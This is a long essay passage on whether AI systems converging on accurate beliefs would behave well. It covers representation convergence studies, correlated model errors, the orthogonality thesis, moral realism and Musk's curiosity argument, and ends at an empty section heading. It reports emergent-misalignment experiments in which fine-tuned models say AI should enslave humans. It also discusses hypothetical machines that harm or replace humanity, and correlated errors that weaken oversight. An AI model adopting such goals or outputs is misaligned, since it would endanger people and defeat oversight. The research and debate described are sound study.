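In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, evidence brings people with very different opinions into agreement. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads three-quarters of the time. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that it is biased, while Ben thinks there is only a 1% chance. They watch the same flips, and three-quarters of them come up heads.

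| Flips | Heads | Anna's credence in the bias | Ben's credence in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 60 | above 0.999 | 0.997 |

The theorem extends this to evidence of any kind. If two agents update on the same observations by Bayes' rule, and their priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, each agent can be certain that their predictions about all later observations will become arbitrarily close. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

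The agents have to rule out the same possibilities. If Carl gives the biased-coin hypothesis a credence of exactly zero, no run of heads will raise it, and he will never agree with Anna.

They can also rule out the same possibilities and both be wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben had considered only coins that land heads 50% or 60% of the time. If they watched a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, both would become nearly certain that the rate was 60%, the closer of the two options. The theorem guarantees agreement only according to the agents' own beliefs, so it doesn't rule out errors caused by a possibility they both left out from the start.

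Language models fit these conditions badly. Companies train them on different selections of text, nobody knows which possibilities a network's design excludes, and in the coin-flip tests some models updated too little and others too much. The theorem also concerns predictions of the observations agents receive. In pretraining those observations are text, so at best two models would come to agree about what people write.

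### Theories that make the same predictions

Two systems can agree about every observation and still disagree about what produces those observations. Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth. His theory put the planets in the same places in the sky as Copernicus's did, and it also explained the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. If an astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in Tycho's theory and 0.1 in Copernicus's, observations that both theories made equally likely would never have changed those credences.

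Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) defines it as two or more theories having indistinguishable observable consequences but conflicting accounts of what nobody can observe. Sometimes a better instrument makes it possible to tell the theories apart. In the 1720s James Bradley measured small yearly shifts in the positions of stars, which a moving Earth explains. In other cases the theories look permanently indistinguishable. Newton's physics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed.

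Scientific realists answer that agreement and success would be a great coincidence if the theories behind them were not at least roughly true. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* traces this argument to the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam, who said that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. But a successful theory can still be partly wrong. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in an ether implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept Fresnel's mathematics of waves, so a realist can say that the theory was right about the part that produced the prediction. Two AI systems that predict equally well may therefore agree on mathematical structure and still disagree about what the world contains.

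### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Systems could also agree because the world's structure makes some concepts more useful than others. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Someone across the room from a balloon who wants to know whether it will burst needs only a few summary quantities, such as its pressure and temperature, because the path of each molecule makes no noticeable difference at that distance. Any person or machine that has to predict events from a distance should therefore find the same summaries useful. The theorems about world models give this some support, since competent agents in the same environment must have learned roughly the same transition probabilities.

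The summaries a system needs depend on what it has to predict. Pressure and temperature are enough to predict whether a balloon will burst, but predicting whether it will catch fire near a match also requires knowing whether it contains helium or hydrogen. Systems that share concepts may still hold very different beliefs. An astrologer and an astronomer both have the concept of Mars, but they disagree about whether it affects people's relationships.

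### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that the internal representations of neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network is supposed to recover a model of the things that cast them.

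A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers from two networks have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists have in common, so a picture and caption that share three of their ten neighbours score 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average.

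The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models, including ones trained only on pictures. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many visual tasks were more alike than the weak ones. But the highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

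"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do only a few. Larger networks can get closer to the best solution, so two large ones are more likely to end up with similar solutions. Training also favours simple solutions, which leaves networks less room to fit the same data in different ways.

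Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world, for a learner that has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In its best solution, the similarity of two observations is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. For example, if red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes, chance would put them together in 1%. If they appear together in 2%, their similarity is log 2, or about 0.69. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so a learner trained on either finds the same similarities. A test on colours gave some support, because how often colours appear together in photographs and how language models represent colour words both produced roughly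 the arrangement that people perceive.

The proof needs that one-to-one match, but real pictures and sentences don't have it. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture can express a belief in free speech. They also suggest that networks may be growing alike for reasons unrelated to reality, because researchers tend to aim for humanlike systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. They expect a larger model's biases to match those of its data more closely, so even complete convergence could preserve a mistake that most writers make.

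### What remains after correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores need correcting because larger networks can look more alike by chance, for two reasons. First, their representations are wider, meaning that they contain more numbers, and some similarity measures rise with width even when two representations are unrelated. Second, larger networks have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a network of 24 layers and one of 32 have 768 chances to get a high score by chance.

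The correction repeats the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers, with the captions shuffled so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely reach counts. If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

The correction changed the results for one kind of measure much more than for the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, and reaches 1 when two representations have the same overall shape. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but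 not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the original.

Later papers disagree about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of connections, known as a minimum spanning tree, and compared the trees. The models' agreement on these links also survived the correction, which would extend the convergence beyond small neighbourhoods. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. They also found that the correction can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models,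 it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, apparently because of the search for the best layers. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They regard convergence in overall shape as an open question.

Another problem is that ten neighbours out of 1,024 make a coarse test. With so few pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be some other vehicle, because the pool contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool to 15 million items, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger pool, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover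 a much smaller distance than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap held steady when they increased the number of neighbours with the pool.

Koepke and colleagues also found that stronger language models no longer matched vision models much better than weaker ones did. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), by Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, found that the trend did continue for newer models if the captions were clean and informative, though vision and language models remained far less alike than two models of the same kind. The best-supported conclusion is that models trained on pictures and models trained on text sort the world into similar broad categories, such as cars, and people seldom need an AI system to settle disputes about those.

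### Alike before training, and alike in failure

Language models also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another. The average fell to 0.612 after training, so learning made the models less alike on this measure.

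Usama and Chang attribute the high starting point to the models' shared design. The figures are uncorrected, and width inflates CKA, but neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. The result is a good reason to distrust a high raw score between two language models. It is weaker evidence against the comparison of vision and language models, because a picture and its caption share no surface features that two untrained networks could pick up.

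The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). If convergence came from contact with reality, one would expect more similarity on the solved problems. Mathematics did show that pattern, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, while questions about science or common sense allow several good lines of reasoning. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, similarity is a better sign of success in subjects where problems have few correct methods.

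The models also became less similar between reading a problem and answering it. Their average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. Two models can therefore represent a question similarly but process it differently, and the user sees only the answer.

### Whether convergence shows contact with reality

Even if two systems' representations matched perfectly, the match wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) begins this objection with a puzzle that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the animal is mistaken when it sees the horse. Or it might represent "dog, or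 horse in bad light", in which case there is no mistake. The pattern of causes alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents.

Measures of similarity between networks record only such patterns. If two networks both react to the horse as they react to dogs, they will match perfectly on that picture. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to show what the structures do inside a network and how they contribute to its successes and failures. A defender of convergence could reply that a shared structure useful for thousands of tasks probably tracks something real. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is the networks' success at those tasks, and their agreement with each other adds little.

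According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), there may be no single best representation to converge on. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, and neither has a defective version of the other's world. On this view, systems share structure where they face similar demands and can otherwise differ without any of them being wrong. This is compatible with Williams's absolute conception, which would have to explain what both the tick and the bat perceive. Neither animal, though, would have any use for such a conception.

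### Shared mistakes

Agreement between systems is a weaker sign of truth when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 350 language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025). The survey found that models often err together, and that more capable models do so more. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve.

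Forecasting is a useful test because the answer does not yet exist when the question is asked. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three now-superseded models from rival companies. The correlation between each pair's errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle with noise".

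The questions had already been resolved, so the models may have seen some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked, because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as before. The filter is crude, since it misses questions where only one model had seen the outcome and removes some that the models may have predicted well.

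A more serious problem is that Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people answer every question by picking a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. Both errors are around −0.5 when an event happens and around 0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, although neither person knows anything or has copied the other. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the research used similar questions and scored people in the same way. The figures of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore don't show how much the models' training has made them alike.

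Spiro's data also suggest that shared mistakes may come from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' errors varied across five subject areas in much the same pattern as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are very few, but we would expect systems that learned from what people wrote to err somewhat like people. Where they do, a chatbot may agree with a person's hunch because it learned a version of the same hunch from people.

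### How many judges a crowd is worth

A crowd can be more accurate than its members because independent errors partly cancel out when one averages them. Suppose each of *N* judges makes errors with variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is

*s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

For *M* independent judges it would be *s*²/*M*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the crowd is worth:

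*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Begin and colleagues applied this to small language models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Errors in separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten runs are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10/7.12, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. For models from different developers, the correlation was about 0.40, so ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

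| Correlation *r* | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. In a simulated market where ten copies of one model bet on the answers, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% a single copy achieved alone. Markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

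Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training. They compared versions of the same model before and after Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. So training can make each copy more reliable while making agreement between copies less informative.

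The tests used only two-option questions, and one would most expect models to fail together on a set of popular misconceptions. The correlation reflects both how hard each question is and any similarity between the models. Whatever the cause, adding more judges can't help with a question that misleads them all.

### When agreement is evidence

The less likely systems would be to agree on a claim if it were false, the more their agreement should raise someone's credence in it. Suppose a user starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and asks systems that are each right 80% of the time. One "yes" multiplies the odds by four, which raises the credence to 0.8. A "yes" from a second, independent system multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the credence to about 0.94. If the second system is instead a copy that always gives the same answer as the first, its "yes" leaves the credence at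 0.8.

Users usually don't know whether the systems they consult are independent or all repeat one source. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and each system is right 80% of the time. If two systems say "yes", the justified credence in that answer is about 0.86. If ten do, it is only about 0.82, because ten independent systems would rarely be unanimous, even about something true, so their unanimity is a sign that they share a source. Complete agreement among many chatbots can therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two.

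Independence here means that a cause of error in one system would not also mislead the other. Different owners do not guarantee this, because rival companies may train on the same web pages, hire raters who share the same assumptions and tune their models on the same tests. Peirce's example of the speed of light shows much stronger independence. The eclipses of Jupiter's moons and Fizeau's apparatus on Earth could each give a wrong figure, but they have so little in common that they are unlikely to give the same wrong figure. A language model's estimate of how much forest a country has lost would gain similar support if it matched a measurement another system made from satellite images, provided that neither system had learned from the other's published results.

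Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two systems that independently multiply two large numbers could each go wrong in millions of ways, so if they get the same product, it is almost certainly right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two systems can easily both give it, especially if it is a popular misconception.

Disagreement between models is informative even when their training data overlaps. If two models give different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look for a record that neither model produced.

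## Whether knowing the truth would make a system act well

Two systems could have the same beliefs, all of them true, and still use them for opposite purposes. The fourth premise, that a system which knows the truth will act well, assumes this won't happen.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality moved from claims about what is the case to conclusions about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For example, "this mushroom is poisonous" doesn't by itself imply that nobody should serve it to guests. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "nobody should poison guests", which is itself a claim about what people ought to do.

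In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from facts alone, using the example of a promise. He argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars" in ordinary circumstances, he has taken on an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only for people who accept the practice of promising. An anthropologist can describe when a tribe counts someone as obliged to do something without thinking that anyone there ought to do it.

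Hume also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Believing there is water in the kitchen will send a person there only if she wants water. This second claim matters more for a machine, because even if someone could prove an "ought" from an "is", the machine might accept the proof and not act on it.

### Same beliefs, opposite goals

Suppose machines A and B each control a floodgate above a town. Both believe that the town would flood with probability 0.9 if the gate were opened and 0.1 if it were kept shut. Each picks the action with the higher expected score. A scores a dry town 1 and a flooded town 0, while B does the reverse.

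| Action | Chance of a flood, according to both | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Keep it shut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A keeps the gate shut and B opens it. More evidence will not make them act alike, because they already agree about everything that evidence could show, and better forecasts would only make B more effective.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, so the machines people actually build could still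 be much more likely to have sensible goals.

Patel raised a human version of the problem with Musk in their 2026 interview. Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries in physics, he said, but nobody would have wanted them to become more powerful for that reason. Musk answered that people trapped in a system may not believe in it, and cited Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, who he said wanted to go to the moon, not make weapons. But von Braun's rockets hit London, and his accurate beliefs about rocketry made them work, whatever he thought about their use.

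### The case for a superhuman moral reasoner

A moral realist can object that the floodgate example leaves something out. If it is a fact that drowning a town is wrong, then either B doesn't know all the facts or it knows this one and ignores it. A machine that reasons better than any human might discover moral truths in the way it discovers theorems, without the self-interest and tribal loyalty that distort human judgment. It might then act on them. This argument needs three premises:

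1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks.
2. Reasoning can reach them.
3. Grasping them motivates an agent to act on them.

Philosophers including Derek Parfit, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch have defended moral truths of this kind. Enoch argues that people cannot seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others. He thinks this gives them a reason to believe in such truths, much as physicists have a reason to believe in electrons because their explanations need them. J. L. Mackie objected in 1977 that moral facts would be very strange, since anyone who knew of them would somehow be required to act. He also thought that moral disagreements are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by some people seeing the facts badly.

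Realists reply that Mackie's argument would also rule out facts about what people ought to believe. Anyone who says a machine should follow the evidence has already accepted one such "ought". This is a good reply to someone who finds every "ought" mysterious. But a person can accept standards for belief because they help with prediction, and moral standards have no such test.

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that reason can reach moral truths. They follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that careful reflection shows one person's good to be no more important than another's. The usual objection is that evolution shaped human moral beliefs. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if natural selection favoured beliefs such as "look after your children" because they helped people reproduce, it would be a remarkable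 coincidence for those beliefs also to match independent moral truths. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that this undermines favouritism toward one's family but not concern for everyone, which natural selection is unlikely to have favoured.

A language model inherits the problem because it learns its moral concepts from what people wrote. It also has no way to check them, because a false belief about justice won't make a machine fail an experiment unless people decide to penalize that belief.

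The claim about motivation is the most doubtful of the three. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to judge an act right is to judge that you would want to do it if you were fully rational, so a rational agent who judges an act right will want to do it. David Brink objected that an amoralist can fully understand what morality requires and not care. Smith replied that amoralists don't really make moral judgments, because they use "right" as a person blind from birth might use "red", often correctly but without full command of the concept.

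If Smith is right, a machine could answer every question in an ethics exam correctly without having grasped any moral truth in his sense, so its developers would need some other way to find out whether it had. Bostrom also allowed that some moral truths might motivate every fully rational agent. But he pointed out that a machine might be very good at prediction and planning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires, and that such a machine would still be dangerous.

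Even a system that knew the moral truth and acted on it might not reassure people. Suppose the moral truth is that the world should contain as much happiness as possible, and suppose machines can be happier than people while using fewer resources. A machine that followed this truth would act well by definition, but it might replace humanity with happier machines.

### Whether superintelligence and arbitrary goals fit together

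In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack the orthogonality thesis from another direction. The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the thesis with the claim that machines will become superintelligent. Müller and Cannon say these two parts use different notions of intelligence. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. But a machine that outdid humans at everything would have general intelligence, which in humans includes asking whether an end is worth pursuing, so a machine that could never ask why it was making paperclips would lack an ability that ordinary people have.

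In a reply the same year, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the standard argument survives. A machine can think about ethics without acting on its conclusions. The paperclip maker could write an excellent essay on why people matter and then consider whether to start caring about them. It would judge that change by its current goal, and caring about people would mean fewer paperclips. It could also be dangerous without having every human ability, since skill at strategy, persuasion and engineering could be enough.

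This reply assumes that the machine has one fixed goal by which it judges every change. People have many half-formed aims, and reflection sometimes changes what they want for its own sake. Language models, which learn from what people write, may resemble them in this. Müller and Cannon therefore give a reason to think that a very intelligent machine could revise a bad goal, but good conduct is guaranteed only if the machine would actually revise it, and for the better.

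### Moral truths may not interlock

Even a machine designed to seek moral truth might not be able to reason its way there as it does in science. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about how models could learn accurately from flawed data. Amodei said that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and that lies do not fit into it.

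In such a web, truths are coherent as well as consistent, so some of them follow from others. Queloz illustrates this with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's example of a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single cross. If you know that the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could fill gaps in its training data in the same way. It could also correct errors, like a detective who finds that several witnesses' matching lies conflict with something he has established for certain.

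Value pluralists, whom Queloz follows, hold that ethics and politics lack this structure. In their view, values such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality are distinct and can conflict, and no common unit measures how much of one is worth giving up for another. If one belief places Paris west of Prague and another places it east, at least one is wrong. But "I ought to tell my friend what I think of his poem" and "I ought to spare his feelings" can conflict without either being a mistake, and a speaker who acts on one may reasonably regret not acting on the other.

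A model that removed such a conflict as an error would make its picture of morality less accurate. Gaps in that picture would also be harder to fill, because knowing that honesty and kindness both matter doesn't settle which matters more to a particular friend on a particular occasion, and neither does knowing how a similar conflict turned out for somebody else.

Queloz's argument is compatible with moral truth. He cites the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who is a realist about values but thinks they don't form a system. He also considers the objection that science, too, is a patchwork of separate models for separate fields. He answers that the scientific models all describe one material world, while nothing comparable underlies values that would force them to fit together.

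Utilitarians will reject Queloz's pluralist starting point. If only one value matters in the end, such as well-being, then moral truths do fit together into a system, and a machine with excellent predictions could calculate the rest. Kantians will also deny that real duties ever conflict. Queloz's conclusion therefore depends on pluralism, which many philosophers accept and many do not.

Moral beliefs also seem to support each other, at least sometimes. Astral Codex Ten imagines AI as a "superintelligent moral reasoner" that would repeat what people did when they rejected slavery. Those people held mostly good principles, such as "be kind" and "promote freedom", but also believed that slavery was acceptable, and they eventually noticed the contradiction. Their other beliefs seem to have helped them correct the error. But consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up, and many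 slaveholders removed the contradiction by deciding that kindness and freedom were only for some people. The post therefore recommends that developers start the machine with good moral principles, which somebody would still have to choose.

Queloz also notes that "What should I do?" can mean "Which action do the relevant considerations favour?" An adviser, human or machine, might answer that correctly, but the person who receives the answer still has to decide whether to act on it. Queloz is writing about people who take advice from AI, but a machine that acts for itself could similarly fail to follow its own best moral advice.

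### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk relies on curiosity, not moral truths, to motivate a machine. He told Patel that a machine that wants to understand the universe has to exist, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. He said it will also want to see where humanity goes, because Earth is more interesting than Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand, Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them.

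The chimpanzees are a poor example for him, because curiosity gave people a reason to put them in laboratories as well as a reason to keep them alive. Until 2015, the US National Institutes of Health kept chimpanzees for experiments because scientists could learn from them. Concern for the animals' welfare did much to end the practice.

Astral Codex Ten makes the same objection at length, arguing that a machine could be interested in people without caring about them. A curious machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer so that it could compare the two halves. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. A machine might also decide that it could learn about people more efficiently by dissecting a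 few thousand and simulating the rest.

The comparison with Mars also sets too low a standard. Suppose a machine could make 10 discoveries a year by watching humanity and 1 by watching the rocks on Mars, but 50 by turning Earth into a giant physics laboratory. Humanity would be more interesting than the rocks, but the machine would discover the most by building the laboratory. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient use of resources for producing truths. They also doubt that training can make a machine care about truth.

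Musk's best answer is that humanity is irreplaceable. He told Patel that a machine that eliminated people would gain only a few more identical robots and lose all the information about how humanity might have developed. A machine that doesn't yet know what it could learn from something unique has a reason to keep it. But Good's theorem about evidence covers only evidence that takes no resources to obtain, and human civilization uses land, energy and materials. Patel also suggested that a machine could make a million varieties of robot, rather than identical ones, and leave humans on Earth. And a machine could preserve the irreplaceable information by keeping a sample of humanity or a detailed record, which could leave most people with nothing.

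Developers would also have to define curiosity, and Astral Codex Ten shows how easily a definition could go wrong. If the machine wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, an empty solar system would suit it well, because it could be sure it knew everything. If it looks for complexity, random noise scores higher than people do under many formal theories. A developer could add that the machine should study what humans find interesting, or study people without hurting them, but either addition would bring human values back in.

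Musk makes an addition of this kind himself. In the interview he said he would emphasize to Grok that it must not "forget to expand human consciousness". That may be a good instruction, but it would be unnecessary if curiosity alone led a machine to pursue that goal.

### Making a machine say what it does not believe

Musk's warning about HAL, the computer in *2001*, is separate from the argument from curiosity. He told Patel that making an AI say things it doesn't believe can make it "go insane and do terrible things". Researchers can test this claim on existing models, which they can't do with the other argument, and several groups have run relevant experiments since 2025.

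In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe emergent misalignment, an effect they named and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge how harmful the answers were. About 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

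Flawed code isn't exactly a falsehood, but training a model on false advice has a similar effect. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models trained on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports broad misalignment after training on wrong advice in many fields, including car maintenance.

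These experiments seem to fit Musk's prediction, but they can't show whether falsehood or harm matters, because bad medical advice is both false and harmful. A control by Betley and colleagues suggests that falsehood isn't the whole explanation. Training on the same flawed code caused almost no broad misalignment when the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. They hypothesize that the apparent intention behind an answer matters, as well as its content.

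### Wrong answers that harm nobody

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, separated falsehood from harm by using wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. If the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid is a mildly wrong answer and floating in the Gulf of Mexico is a wildly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model Qwen3.6-27B on each level.

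Models fine-tuned on the mildest wrong solutions in mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the wildest. In all four fields, the less probability the original model gave to the wrong answers, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved. The fine-tuned models also seemed to keep some of their old beliefs. They gave wrong answers in free responses but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

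A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For example, the researchers trained a model to say that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. They generated the training answers in two ways. In the "instructed" version, they told the model writing the answers to rely on a false claim and never admit that it was false. In the "immersive" version, they gave it a coherent story in which Britain had stayed and told it that it knew the story to be true. They removed these instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

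The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts tested. Among models trained on the instructed version, those that still represented the true fact more strongly, according to a probe of their activations, tended to give more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts. Harm filters were not useful as a warning, and one flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of the false data sets.

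This is the best evidence for Musk's claim, and it closely fits his warning about an AI that says things it doesn't believe. But it supports honesty more than truth. A model that had come to believe, falsely, that Britain stayed in the European Union gave fewer misaligned answers than one that said so while still representing the truth internally. A developer who took the result at face value could make a model safer by deceiving it more thoroughly, which is close to the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned about.

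The same mechanism might make some truths dangerous to teach. If trainers made the second LatGPT say that the Earth goes round the Sun while it still believed otherwise, it too would be saying something it disbelieved. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that an update that contradicts a model's knowledge looks false to the model, even if the update is true. They haven't yet tested facts from after a model's training data ends, so we don't know whether new truths have this effect.

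The experiments were also limited to two model families, Qwen and Gemma, and one method of fine-tuning. The instructed and immersive answers differ in wording as well as in how deeply the models came to believe them, and a simple word-counting program can tell them apart. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training that makes a model avoid a subject or withhold information about it, which is much of what Musk means by political correctness.

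The results also don't fit well with the OpenAI study, in which subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This may be because the advice in that study could hurt someone. A doctor who gives a subtly wrong dose looks more sinister than one who prescribes something absurd, whereas a small error in arithmetic just looks like a mistake.

### What the false answers teach

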